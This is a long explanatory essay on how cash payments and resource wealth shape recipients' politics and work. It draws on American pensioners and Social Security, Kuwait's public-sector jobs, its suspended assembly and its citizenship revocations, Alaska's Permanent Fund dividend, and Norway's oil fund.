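In long interviews with the organisers, almost everyone who received the larger payments said that the money hadn't changed how politically active they were, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Those who avoided politics mostly found it divisive or pointless, or said they had no energy for it. One woman started going to political events, but only because she had made a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic.

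OpenResearch suggests that the payments might have affected political activity more if they had come from the government. The recipients had no reason to lobby anybody, because they knew from the start that the payments would last three years and that no election could change that.

Evidence on longer-lasting or public payments is thin. A Finnish study found that people on unemployment benefits voted more after the government put them on a basic income, but its authors credited better social ties rather than the money. (Casino payments to Eastern Cherokee families didn't change whether the parents voted, though they may have made children from poorer families more likely to vote later.)

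### How a pension turned old people into a political force

Pensioners are a much larger group, and the government pays them. In the 1950s, when Social Security was small and left many old people out, older Americans were less politically active than younger adults. By the early 1980s they were more active. In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* (2012), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security largely caused this change.

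Social Security gave older Americans enough money and free time to take part in politics, and a strong reason to care what the government did. It also gave them a shared interest. Before the program, most old people had to keep working, and nobody thought of them as a distinct group with its own interests. Once the government paid people because of their age, political parties and organisations such as AARP, a large membership group for older Americans, began to court them as a bloc.

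Free time seems to make up for much of the disadvantage of a lower income. Campbell's earlier article, *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (2002), uses a 1990 survey in which people over 65 had more than 12 hours of free time a day, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49, but only about half the average family income. Jobs also help people become politically active, because they teach skills such as running meetings and introduce people to others who are interested in politics. Older Americans got these benefits from clubs and churches instead, which they were at least as likely as younger people to belong to.

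Campbell's best evidence that the pension matters is that poorer pensioners are more active than richer ones on Social Security, even though richer Americans do more of almost every kind of political activity. Poorer pensioners were more likely to have written to an elected official about the program, and richer ones were the least likely to say it had affected their vote. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older people got more than 80 percent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got 18 percent. Education, habit or a lifelong sense of civic duty can't easily explain why the people with the fewest advantages would be the most active on this one subject. Some of the letters may just have been about a late or incorrect payment, though, and poorer people have more reason to write about one.

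It is harder to show how much of the overall rise in activity came from the pension. Over the same decades, older people also became healthier and better educated. Many people also get into the habit of voting as they age, and turnout rises well before anybody draws a pension.

The age gap in turnout is still large. In the Census Bureau's survey after the 2020 presidential election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 said they had voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Turnout among all adults was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2020, at 65.3 percent, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?* (2025).

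American pensioners have also used their influence to protect their benefits. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for people who retired early and delaying a cost-of-living increase. Older people wrote to Congress in large numbers, and politicians soon dropped the idea. Two decades later, pensioners helped defeat George W. Bush's plan to move part of Social Security into private accounts.

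American pensioners did lose some money in 1983, when the pension fund was close to running out. Congress delayed one increase in their pensions by six months and began taxing part of the benefits of the better-off. It also raised the full pension age from 65 to 67, but so slowly that nobody over about 45 had to wait longer. Most of the cost fell on people too young to think of themselves as pensioners. The Qing emperors had similarly cut off the bannermen with the weakest standing first.

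### What active recipients have that passive ones lack

Pensioners have little leverage, so their influence must come from their political voice. Comparing them with other recipients suggests what that voice depends on.

| Group | Claim to the money | Organisation | Votes | Threat to the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pensioners | Set out in law | AARP, clubs and churches | Yes, and parties compete for them | Proposed cuts, widely reported |
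| Ultra-Orthodox students in Israel | Budget deals and a disputed exemption | Their own parties and rabbis | Yes, and coalitions need them | Court rulings and draft laws |
| Swedish lottery winners | Private property | None | Yes, but too few to matter | Only a possible return of taxes on wealth |
| People in the American cash experiment | A gift for three years | None | Yes, but no election affected the payments | None, because they knew the end date |

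A legal entitlement gives many strangers the same claim, so a proposal to cut it affects all of them at once. It also makes the cut visible, because somebody has to propose changing the law. When a government lets a payment shrink without a decision, as the new Chinese republic did with the bannermen's stipends, people have no obvious moment to object. Social Security pensions rise automatically with prices, which may have mattered because politicians who wanted to save money had to propose a cut openly.

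A benefit can make people more politically active even if it is less secure than it looks. Congress can change Social Security whenever it likes, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to their benefits. Recipients also don't need to feel that they paid for the benefit. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* (2021) cites evidence that Medicaid, which provides health insurance to Americans on low incomes, also made people more politically active. Campbell thinks it helped, though, that Social Security carried no stigma.

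Threats seem to turn concern into action only among people who can act together. Residents of Boston's West End failed to organise even though they were about to lose their homes. Pensioners in 1981 had organisations that could tell them about the cuts, and politicians expected to face these voters at the next election. Lottery winners had no organisation and little to defend, and their views changed mainly on the taxes that could take their winnings.

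These comparisons can't show which condition matters most, because American pensioners have all four and most of the other groups lack several. Pensioners also have a clear identity separate from people with jobs. If nearly everybody lived on a public income, recipients would be a majority that no elected government could safely ignore, but they might no longer see themselves as a group. A government could then cut payments to one age group or region at a time.

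## Gulf citizens: public jobs, migrant labour and the limits of citizenship

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) pass much of their oil and gas income on to their citizens, mostly by giving them government jobs. Migrants do most of the other work and have no vote. This has made citizens comfortable, but only citizens get a share, and since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people.

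### What citizens get

The most valuable benefit is a government job. In mid-2025 the government employed more than four-fifths of the roughly 449,000 Kuwaitis in the workforce, according to official figures in Zawya's *Kuwait sees growth in labor market*. Only 4.2 percent of workers in private companies were Kuwaiti. Government jobs are secure and pay well. The Times Kuwait reported that Kuwaitis in government jobs earned an average of 1,605 dinars a month (about $5,200), compared with 1,401 dinars for those in private companies.

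Kuwaitis also get free schooling and health care, and pay a small fraction of what their electricity costs to produce. Couples can apply for a house, or for land and an interest-free loan, though many wait more than ten years. Qatar and the UAE have similar housing schemes. Salaries and subsidies make up 76 percent of spending in Kuwait's 2026–27 budget, according to the Arab News article *Kuwait forecasts 54.7% rise in fiscal deficit as oil revenues weaken*.

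At the end of 2024 Kuwait's cabinet made full pensions available to women at 50 and men at 55, to bring younger people into the workforce (Arab Times, *Women at 50, Men at 55 Now Eligible for Full Retirement Pension*, 2025). An ordinary employer would rarely want to pay experienced staff to leave at 50. The policy makes more sense if the jobs are partly a way of sharing out money, because each retirement frees a salary for somebody else.

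Foreigners make up about 70 percent of Kuwait's residents and nearly 90 percent of those in Qatar and the UAE. Most need a job to keep their residence permits, and very few become citizens, however long they stay.

### Checking three figures about Qatar

Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to illustrate life after full automation, with robots in place of migrant workers. Their often-quoted figures are mostly right.

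| Claim | What the official figures and rules say |
|---|---|
| Migrants are 94% of the workforce | Correct. The figure was 94.3% in 2024. |
| Citizens can retire early at 50 | Correct, but only after 25 years of contributions. The normal age is 60. |
| The minimum pension is over $5,700 a month | The minimum is about $4,100. A housing allowance of up to $1,650 can bring it to about $5,770. |

Qataris could previously retire at 40 after 15 years of contributions, and more than 60 percent of retirees had left early. The government thought the country was losing too much expertise, so a 2022 law raised the minimum age to 50 in steps, as Gulf Times' *Amir issues laws to raise pensions* explains. At least 20 of the 25 years must be actual service, according to Clyde & Co's *Qatar's Social Insurance Law* (2024). Someone who has never had a job therefore can't claim this pension at 50.

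The remaining 6 percent are Qataris who work or are looking for work, so the 94 percent figure is not evidence of a class living on the labour of others. In the 2024 labour force survey reported in Gulf Labour Markets and Migration's *Qatar*, 66 percent of Qatari men and 44 percent of Qatari women aged 15 or over were in the labour force. Most of the rest were students, housewives or pensioners. Fewer than 500 Qataris were unemployed, and 3,268, or 1.4 percent, fell into a leftover category that includes people who could work but don't want to.

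On paper, then, very few Qataris of working age live at leisure. But about 70 percent of those who work are in government departments and only 8 percent are in private companies, where non-Qataris outnumber them by more than 170 to one (Gulf Labour Markets and Migration). These statistics do not show how much of a Qatari salary pays for useful work and how much is a share of the gas revenue.

### Why the money comes as a salary

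Gulf governments sometimes hand out cash. In 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars to mark two national anniversaries. But these governments have several reasons to prefer giving citizens jobs.

When oil money arrived, the new Gulf states needed teachers, clerks and policemen, so hiring citizens was useful as well as popular. Jobs also fit people's sense of what they deserve, because a salary lets them receive oil money and still feel that they have earned a living. Kuwait's constitution describes work as a duty that personal dignity requires, and obliges the state to try to make it available.

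Public jobs probably suit rulers too, because a ruler can give the better ones to loyal families and withhold promotion from critics. Equal cash payments set out in law would be much harder to use this way, and would give every citizen the same entitlement to defend, as Social Security did for American pensioners. Paying every adult would also mean paying students and housewives, who receive no salary now.

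The drawback is that people have to give up the government salary to do other work. A Kuwaiti who earns 1,600 dinars a month in a ministry and could earn 1,400 in a private company would lose 200 by moving. If the state paid her the 1,600 in cash whatever she did, the private job would add 1,400 to her income, and even a job paying 500 might be worth taking. Lottery winners keep the prize when they go to work, which is one reason most of them carry on working. A Gulf citizen loses most of her share of the rent by leaving the public sector, unless the state makes up the difference.

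### What public jobs do to private work and schooling

Private employers have little reason to compete for citizens, because they can hire migrants for much less. The UAE has tried to change this with subsidies and penalties. Its Nafis programme gives financial support to citizens in private jobs. In 2023 it began charging companies that miss their targets for hiring citizens 6,000 dirhams (about $1,600) a month for each unfilled place. The UAE government's *Emiratis employment in private sector* says the monthly charge rises by 1,000 dirhams a year until 2026.

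The number of Emiratis in private jobs rose by 377 percent between 2021 and late 2025, to 171,000, according to Gulf News' *UAE workforce jumps 12.4% in 2025 as new firms surge, MoHRE says*. By mid-2026 it was over 190,000 (Gulf News' *More than 190,000 Emiratis now employed by UAE private sector*). So citizens will take private jobs if the terms are good enough. But some companies may be hiring them mainly to avoid the charge, and the totals don't show how much work the new employees have to do. In PwC's *Emiratisation survey 2023*, as many as two-thirds of the Emiratis in private companies were considering a return to the public sector. (The consultancy questioned only 500 people, and it sells advice to employers on keeping such staff.)

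Qatar has also tried to make citizens more productive and private work more attractive, but the French treasury (Direction générale du Trésor) thinks the country faces structural obstacles that will be hard to overcome.

Expecting a government job could also weaken students' reasons to study. If a ministry will hire almost any graduate, a student needs the degree but not necessarily the skills. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development* reports that Kuwaiti schools and universities don't produce enough skilled workers for private companies. In a 2019 international mathematics test, Kuwait's ten-year-olds scored 383 on a scale with a midpoint of 500. Bad teaching is a more likely explanation for their scores than the prospect of government jobs, because children that young aren't planning careers. But secure jobs for teachers could be one reason the teaching is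 bad.

Evidence on how hard Gulf civil servants work is poor. Stories about employees who do almost nothing are common, and overstaffing makes them believable, but anecdotes can't show how typical such people are. A ministry's output is also hard to measure in any country.

### Women, men and their health

Public employment seems to have helped women into work. Kuwaiti women hold more government jobs than Kuwaiti men, with about 157,000 to the men's 121,000 in the spring of 2016 (Gulf Labour Markets and Migration's *Kuwait*), though counts like this often leave out soldiers, who are mostly men. Private companies are less attractive to women, who earn an average of 1,112 dinars a month there, compared with 1,654 for men. In the UAE, however, women make up 70 percent of the young Emiratis in private jobs, according to Gulf News' *Number of Emirati women in private-sector jobs rises 128 per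 cent*. Low-paid domestic workers probably make it easier for mothers to work in all three countries.

People in the Gulf are fairly satisfied with their lives. The 2025 World Happiness Report gives the UAE an average of about 6.8 out of 10 and Kuwait 6.6, close to the American figure of 6.7. Those averages mix citizens with migrants, so they don't show how content citizens are. People may also be reluctant to complain to an interviewer in a country that punishes critics.

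Health is a bigger worry. The International Diabetes Federation estimated that, after adjusting for age, about 25 percent of adults in Kuwait had diabetes in 2021, compared with 20 percent in Qatar, 16 percent in the UAE and 10 percent worldwide. A Qatari government survey in 2012 found that 41 percent of Qatari citizens were obese.

Easy jobs and servants may contribute to obesity in the Gulf, but so could diet, heat, cars and inherited risk. Americans, most of whom have ordinary jobs, are about as likely to be obese as Qataris. To isolate the effect of easy work, researchers would need to compare citizens who got undemanding government jobs with similar citizens who didn't.

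Good ethnography would help too. Anthropologists have written several detailed books about migrants in the Gulf, but long-term fieldwork among its citizens is much rarer, especially inside government offices and among people who retired in their forties. Many Kuwaiti men spend their evenings at a diwaniya, a regular gathering in somebody's house where they talk, play cards and argue about politics. We know much less about what a civil servant with little to do gets out of his working day, or whether his colleagues respect him.

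### Kuwait's elected assembly

The diwaniya has been politically important because Kuwaitis, unlike Qataris and Emiratis, have had an elected assembly with real power. The assembly could pass laws, approve the budget, question ministers and hold votes of no confidence in them. It also had a say in who would be the next emir, the country's hereditary ruler. But the emir appointed the government, and until 2005 only men could vote.

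Kuwaitis wanted a say in government before the country began exporting oil in 1946. Their rulers then depended on merchants, who paid customs duties. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* traces elected councils back to 1921. The council of 1938 tried to take control of government decisions, and the ruler shut it down by force within months.

The council's chairman, Abdullah al-Salim Al-Sabah, was himself a member of the ruling family. He was emir when Kuwait became independent in 1961, and he helped shape the constitution under which Kuwaitis elected their first National Assembly in January 1963.

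This fits poorly with rentier state theory, because the emir gave up some of his power when oil revenue had already freed him from relying on the merchants' taxes. He had other reasons to want his people's support. Iraq claimed Kuwait as soon as Kuwait became independent, and a small state that could not defend itself needed citizens who wanted it to survive.

Later emirs suspended the assembly twice, from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. Former members and civic groups campaigned for its return each time, and in 1989 and 1990 diwaniyas became meeting places for a large pro-democracy movement. After Iraq invaded, the exiled ruling family met prominent Kuwaitis in the Saudi city of Jeddah in October 1990. The family had lost its territory and most of its oil income, and it needed Kuwaitis to say that it was still their government. That need gave the Kuwaitis leverage they had usually lacked,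 and American pressure after the war added to it. Kuwait held elections in October 1992.

### Why the emir suspended it again

Kuwait's emir, Mishal al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, suspended the assembly on 10 May 2024 for up to four years, together with seven articles of the constitution, including the one that forbids suspending the constitution. He said he would not allow people to exploit democracy "to destroy the state", and complained of deadlock and of politicians who interfered in the choice of his successor.

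Kuwait's parliament and government were in fact deadlocked. Only one of the ten assemblies elected between 2006 and 2024 completed its term. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, members blocked a replacement for a government borrowing law that had expired in 2017, so the state had to cover its deficits from savings. They also resisted cuts to public wages and subsidies, and a value-added tax that the Gulf states had agreed on. The UAE, which has no comparable parliament, introduced its value-added tax in 2018.

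The members suspected that the government would waste borrowed money or use it to put off reform, and several had won their seats by promising to defend public jobs and subsidies. When the emir called a fresh election in April 2024, voters returned a similar assembly, in which the opposition held 29 of the 50 seats. Kuwaitis were using their political voice to protect their incomes, much as American pensioners do. The arrangement was unstable because the assembly could stop the government from acting but could not replace it with one of its own.

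In *Kuwait in Suspended Animation* (2024), the political scientist Nathan Brown accepts much of the emir's description and thinks that too many people could veto a decision and hardly anyone could make one. But he doubts that suspending the assembly will help. The 2024 order repeated the 1976 order almost word for word, and after both earlier suspensions the rulers failed to amend the constitution and eventually restored it. Brown also warns that a long suspension could leave Kuwait with an unaccountable government and a ruling family that treats public money as its own.

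The emir promised to appoint a committee within six months to propose amendments. More than a year later, he had not done so, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He had meanwhile chosen a crown prince without the assembly's approval and allowed the government to borrow up to 30 billion dinars (about $97 billion).

Few Kuwaitis protested. Some were tired of the deadlock, and others may have been afraid. Public pressure took years to build after the earlier suspensions, so protests may still come.

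Protest has since become riskier. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights, a campaign group, reports that on 5 September 2026 Kuwait's highest appeal court gave final prison sentences of one to three years to five former members, including Musallam Al-Barrak, a well-known opposition politician who is now abroad. The court also convicted 12 other former members but did not sentence them. Most of the charges concerned social media posts, including criticism of a government programme to collect fingerprints and face scans. The offences included spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers. Three days later another court upheld an eight-year sentence for a former member, Mohammed Al-Mutairi.

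### Losing citizenship

Without an assembly to stop it, Kuwait's government has also reduced the number of citizens by revoking people's nationality. Since 2024 it has published lists of these people in a newspaper. There is no official total. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cited estimates of up to 42,000, or 2.7 percent of Kuwait's 1.55 million citizens. *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026) gives an estimate of 70,000 by September 2026, or between 250,000 and 300,000 with dependants.

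Stockwood calls the larger figure almost a quarter of the Kuwaiti population, but it is 16 to 19 percent of 1.55 million. The figure is also an estimate by a group that campaigns against the policy. Even the lower counts are very large for a country this size.

Many of these people were women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying a Kuwaiti. Stockwood explains that people who lose their nationality also lose their valid identity papers, and without those they lose access to their bank accounts, jobs, pensions, schools and health care. They have a year to recover an old nationality or find a new one, which is nearly impossible for someone whose grandfather naturalised. Kuwait already had more than 90,000 stateless residents, known as Bidoon, whose families never obtained citizenship.

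The government has made some exceptions. Foreign wives may be able to keep their jobs and some benefits, and from September 2026 some former citizens could get residence permits for up to ten years (Arab Times, *Kuwait Grants Up to 10-Year Residency to Those Who Lost Citizenship*, 2026).

The authorities say they are revoking the nationality of people who had forged papers, held a second nationality or gone through improper procedures, according to Khaberni's *الكويت تحرم المتجنسين من حق الانتخاب والترشح* (2026). Fraud is believable where citizenship is worth so much, and one of the new rules deals with people who registered strangers as their children, but fraud can't explain the whole policy. The emir has spoken of restoring Kuwait to its "rightful people, clean and free of impurities". Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) objects that the executive can now revoke nationality on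 broad grounds, even from people who are Kuwaiti by origin, and that the courts offer little protection. Several people who lost their nationality were critics of the government.

In August 2026 the government also cut the political rights of naturalised people who are still citizens. The cabinet approved the change on 18 August (Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet Approves Major Judicial, Economic Court and Nationality Law Reforms* (2026)), and it became Decree-Law 79. According to ARY News' *Kuwait amends nationality law* (2026), naturalised Kuwaitis may not vote, stand for election or sit in a legislative body. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights says the ban also covers their descendants. The ban has little effect now because Kuwait has no elected assembly, but if the assembly returns, fewer Kuwaitis will be able to vote for it.

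### Why sharing a rent makes newcomers expensive

Suppose N citizens share a yearly rent of R, and each gets R/N. A new citizen makes the others worse off unless he adds at least R/N to the common fund. A newcomer with a decent job may well do so in a country funded by taxes, but in one funded by oil, with no income tax, he adds almost nothing and takes a full share.

Kuwait's 2026–27 budget projected 12.8 billion dinars of oil revenue, or about 8,300 dinars (roughly $27,000) for each of the country's 1.55 million citizens. If 70,000 people lost their entire share, everybody else's would rise by nearly 5 percent, the reverse of the dilution that impoverished the bannermen. Citizens therefore have a financial reason to support revoking other people's citizenship, whatever they feel about foreigners.

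The same arithmetic explains how these countries can welcome so many migrants but so few new citizens. A foreign engineer adds as much to the economy as a naturalised one but has no claim on the rent. Citizens gain from the extra labour but would have to share the rent with anyone naturalised, so they can favour open borders for workers while keeping citizenship closed.

Votes and nationalist feeling probably matter at least as much as money in Kuwait's revocations of citizenship. In the 1960s and 1970s the rulers naturalised many Bedouin tribesmen to gain loyal voters, even though each new citizen reduced everyone else's share. Many tribal politicians later joined the opposition, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute names tribal figures among the main targets of the revocations. Its report also quotes Brian Katulis, an analyst who thinks the government wants to save on welfare, but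 the saving would be modest. At 8,300 dinars each, 70,000 people would account for about 6 percent of the budget deficit, and less if foreign wives keep some of their benefits.

Citizens whose families have been in Kuwait since before 1920 gain in the short run, but they may not be safe. The government has now established that it can revoke citizenship by decree, and fewer citizens will be left to object the next time.

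### War, taxes and subsidies

In 2026 Kuwait lost much of its oil income for a time. The war between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Kuwait's tankers have to use. By August exports had been largely halted for months, according to *'No substitute': Kuwait's future tied to Hormuz strait fate* (El-Tabei, 2026).

The budget already forecast a deficit of 9.8 billion dinars ($31.9 billion), even assuming that oil would keep flowing (Alhurra). Salaries and subsidies alone come to about 19.8 billion dinars, more than the government's expected revenue of 16.3 billion. At the budgeted rate, each month without exports costs another 1.1 billion.

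The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit* (2026) reports that, before the export halt, the government was considering new taxes and changes to public services such as health care and education. The World Bank recommends holding down the public wage bill, limiting subsidies to people who need them and raising more revenue from sources other than oil. The emir could decree all of these measures immediately because there is no assembly to block them.

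Salaries seem to be the last thing anyone wants to cut. In 2024 Kuwait's finance minister promised that citizens' salaries would be safe and said subsidies would go to those in real need (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Finance Minister Forecasts $85 Bn Deficit Over Next Four Years*). The Kuwaiti economist Mohammed Al-Qattan told Alhurra that spending cuts could no longer wait but could begin with new and nonessential projects. Kuwait can also borrow now and has one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, so it can keep paying salaries for years.

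The emir may be protecting public salaries because most Kuwaiti workers depend on them and a cut would anger them all at once. If so, citizens have kept some influence over the one thing nearly all of them share, even without an assembly. People who lose their nationality, a few hundred at a time in lists published in the newspaper, don't have this protection.

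## Sharing resource wealth by rule: Alaska, Norway, the Eastern Cherokee and Nauru

Kuwait's government decides how much of the oil money a person gets by deciding who gets a job and who counts as a citizen. Alaska, Norway, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and Nauru have tried to share their wealth by general rules instead. Alaska's yearly dividend doesn't seem to have stopped many people from working, and casino payments seem to have helped poor Cherokee children a good deal. But Alaska's politicians stopped following their dividend formula in 2016, and Nauru lost most of the fortune it had set aside for when its phosphate ran out.

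### How Alaska works out its dividend

Alaska's legislators quickly spent the state's first big oil windfall, nearly $900 million. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Legislators can't spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but they can spend its earnings.

In 1980 the legislature decided to pay part of the earnings to residents, with more for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck this down, so since 1982 everyone has received the same amount. Children qualify, as do refugees and foreigners with permanent residence, once they have lived in the state for a year. Established Alaskans had the same financial reason as Kuwaitis to deny newcomers a full share, but a court they didn't control stopped them.

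The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* sets out the dividend formula. Officials add up the fund's net income over the last five years, take 21 percent of the total and divide half of that equally among everyone eligible. The fund earned $25 billion over a recent five-year period, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*. Twenty-one percent of that is $5.25 billion, and half of that is about $2.6 billion, or a little over $4,000 for each of more than 600,000 people.

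Eligible Alaskans each received $1,200 in October 2026, including a one-off $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

### Whether Alaskans work less

Lottery studies show how people respond to money that their neighbours don't get, whereas Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied what happens when a whole state gets it. Because the dividend went to all of Alaska, they had to compare Alaska with other states. For employment, they used a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota, chosen to resemble Alaska in the five years before the first payment.

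From 1982 to 2014, the share of people with a job was almost identical in Alaska and the comparison group. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska, an increase of 17 percent over its earlier level, and married women accounted for much of it. To check whether chance could explain the part-time difference, Jones and Marinescu repeated the calculation for other states and other starting years. Only 2 percent of these 1,836 tests produced a difference as large as Alaska's.

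Some Alaskans probably cut their hours, but others may have taken part-time jobs instead of not working at all. The part-time result also depends somewhat on the choice of comparison states. When Jones and Marinescu used the same comparison states for both outcomes, employment in Alaska came out 3.2 points higher, and the rise in part-time work became too uncertain to rule out chance.

The average household received about $3,900 a year, worth about $119,000 over a lifetime. If Alaskans had responded like the Swedish lottery winners, employment would have fallen by 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that it didn't fall because Alaskans spend much of the money locally, so shops and builders hire more people. They estimate from other research on local spending that this would raise employment by about one point, offsetting most of the expected drop.

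This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The margin of error for employment runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so a fall as large as lottery results would suggest can't be ruled out. As the explanation implies, employment fell in industries that sell outside Alaska but not in those that serve local customers. However, the comparison states were a poor match for Alaska on that measure. The explanation also depends on businesses needing more staff to serve more customers.

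Few people could live on the dividend, so Alaska can't show what people would do if they could afford to stop working. But judging by Alaska, a modest payment to everyone is unlikely to make large numbers of people quit their jobs. In a 2017 survey, 55 percent of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on work, 21 percent said it had a good effect and 16 percent a bad one.

### The fight since 2016

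In May 2016 Alaska's legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker, who didn't want to draw deeper into the state's savings, vetoed almost half of it. Each Alaskan got $1,022, about half what they had expected.

A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 they lost. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance. According to the Alaska Supreme Court, the 1976 amendment made an exception for royalties deposited in the fund but not for the fund's earnings. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" do. For more than thirty years Alaskans had received what looked like a legal entitlement, but it depended on the legislature choosing to fund it each year.

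In 2018 the legislature passed another rule, which limits what the state can take from the fund's earnings each year to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. For the budget year that began in July 2026, that average was $79.9 billion, so the state could take $4.0 billion. The legislature never repealed the old dividend formula, and a full dividend under it would use about two-thirds of the $4.0 billion. A $1,000 dividend per person uses about a sixth and leaves the rest for services.

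Since then the amount has depended on yearly bargaining. In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed roughly $3,900 and the legislature settled on $1,000, the smallest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)). The 2026 payment was $1,200, which included another $1,000 dividend and an extra $200 from high oil prices during the Iran war (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (2026)).

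Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed to end the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone's *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* (2026)). The payment would be a poor deal for someone who could count on $1,000 a year for life, because $10,000 invested at 5 percent yields only $500 a year. It would suit someone who planned to leave Alaska or expected politicians to keep cutting the dividend.

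By October, Walker was no longer a candidate. In a televised debate, Bernadette Wilson called for the full dividend under the old formula, while Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins wanted a constitutional limit on overspending to make a dividend affordable in the long run (Davis's *Recap* (2026)). Kreiss-Tomkins won (Stone's *Alaska elects Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins governor* (2026)), though voters had many other reasons for their choice.

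### Cash or schools

Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed the Permanent Fund, hoped that dividends would give Alaskans a personal reason to protect it, and to some extent they did. In 1999, legislators asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83 percent said no. The fund has also kept growing, to $91.9 billion by 2026 (Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026)). The constitution protects the principal whether or not the public cares about it, but the earnings have had only politicians' restraint and, since 2018, an ordinary law to protect them.

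It is harder to tell whether the dividend made people prefer cash to public services. Jones and Marinescu found signs that Alaska spent less on education after 1982 than similar states did, but they call this evidence suggestive at best. The clearest test came in 2019, when Dunleavy, who had won office by promising full dividends, tried to pay for larger ones with deep cuts, including to the state university. Opponents launched a petition to remove him, and he gave up some of the cuts, but voters re-elected him in 2022. In 2026, the state split some of the extra oil revenue from the war fairly evenly between schools, which were due to get $115 million (Smith's *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (2026)), and the $200 energy payments, which cost a little over $120 million.

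People's preferences also depend on how else the state would raise the money. Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980. Cutting everyone's dividend by $3,000 takes $12,000 from a family of four whether its members are cleaners or surgeons, while an income tax would take much more from the surgeons. Keithley (2026) argues for the dividend on these grounds in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*. Among Alaskans who want equally good schools, the rich have a financial reason to favour dividend cuts and the poor have one to favour a tax.

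The fund's earnings now provide most of the state's unrestricted revenue. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation has put the share at more than 55 percent and, in *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, at more than 66 percent. Anyone who uses a state road or wants to avoid an income tax therefore has a reason to defend the fund even if the dividend disappears, but less reason to defend the dividend itself.

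### Norway saves the money and spends the return

Norway had an elected parliament from 1814 and high taxes long before the first big oil discovery in its waters in 1969, so it didn't have to build a state while sharing out its oil wealth.

The Norwegian government takes most of the profit from oil and gas, through its own stakes in the fields and a 78 percent tax on the companies. Since 1996 it has put the money into a fund that invests only abroad, so that the income doesn't flood the domestic economy. Parliament pays for most of the national budget with ordinary taxes and takes the rest from the fund. Under a 2001 guideline, it should take no more over time than the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated this return at 4 percent and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. Parliament can take more in a recession and less in a boom.

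Norway's fund is worth about $2 trillion, or $340,000 per citizen, according to Slashdot's *Can a Country Be Too Rich?*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. Three percent of that is about $10,000 per citizen a year, more than twice Alaska's full dividend. Norway spends it on pensions, hospitals and other public services, and pays no dividend to citizens.

A simple majority in parliament could abandon the guideline, so it has less legal force than the protection of Alaska's principal. It has lasted because the main parties accept it. The guideline limits spending to a percentage of the fund rather than a fixed amount, so when stock markets rise, politicians can spend more without raising taxes. Fund money now covers about a fifth of the budget.

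### Whether Norway became too rich

In January 2025 Martin Bech Holte, an economist who had run the consultancy McKinsey's Norwegian branch, published a bestseller whose title means "The Country That Became Too Rich". He argues that easy money has made the state bloated and the country less productive. According to Slashdot's summary of some of the evidence, Norway has had the slowest productivity growth of any wealthy country over the past two decades, its workers take 27.5 sick days a year, and its students score below the average for rich countries although it spends far more per student.

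*Korrigerte sider fra Alternativt statsbudsjett* (2025), a document from Holte's publisher, Kagge Forlag, estimates the damage at 380 billion kroner a year in lost income, based on its calculation that output per unit of capital has fallen by more than 8 percent in about fifteen years. The fund supplied 430 billion kroner in 2024, so by this estimate Norwegians lose nearly as much as they gain.

The calculation is weak. Output per unit of capital normally falls when a country invests heavily, because businesses tend to make the most profitable investments first. A fall therefore doesn't show that money was wasted or that the fund was responsible. The other evidence doesn't show that the fund was responsible either. Students' scores have also dropped in Finland and Iceland, which have no oil. Norway's oil output has declined since the early 2000s as fields have aged, which lowers productivity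 figures for the whole economy whatever the government does with its savings.

Other economists disagree about how seriously to take Holte. Gunnar Eskeland of the Norwegian School of Economics sympathized with Holte's worry that public wealth has made Norwegians less interested in private owners who risk their own money (*Government wealth can weaken private effort*, NHH, 2025). One reply in the BI Business Review's *Solidaritet under press* collection agrees with Holte's main message. Another says that economists know too little about why productivity growth has fallen, and that Holte's explanations deserve attention.

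The economic historian Ola Innset answered that Norway's problem is too many rich people rather than too much wealth. He worries more about inequality and a weakening welfare state (The Week, 2025). Øystein Olsen, a former central bank governor, and Eivind Thomassen wrote a book in reply, *Our Rich Country* (OMFIF, *Is Norway too rich for its own good?*).

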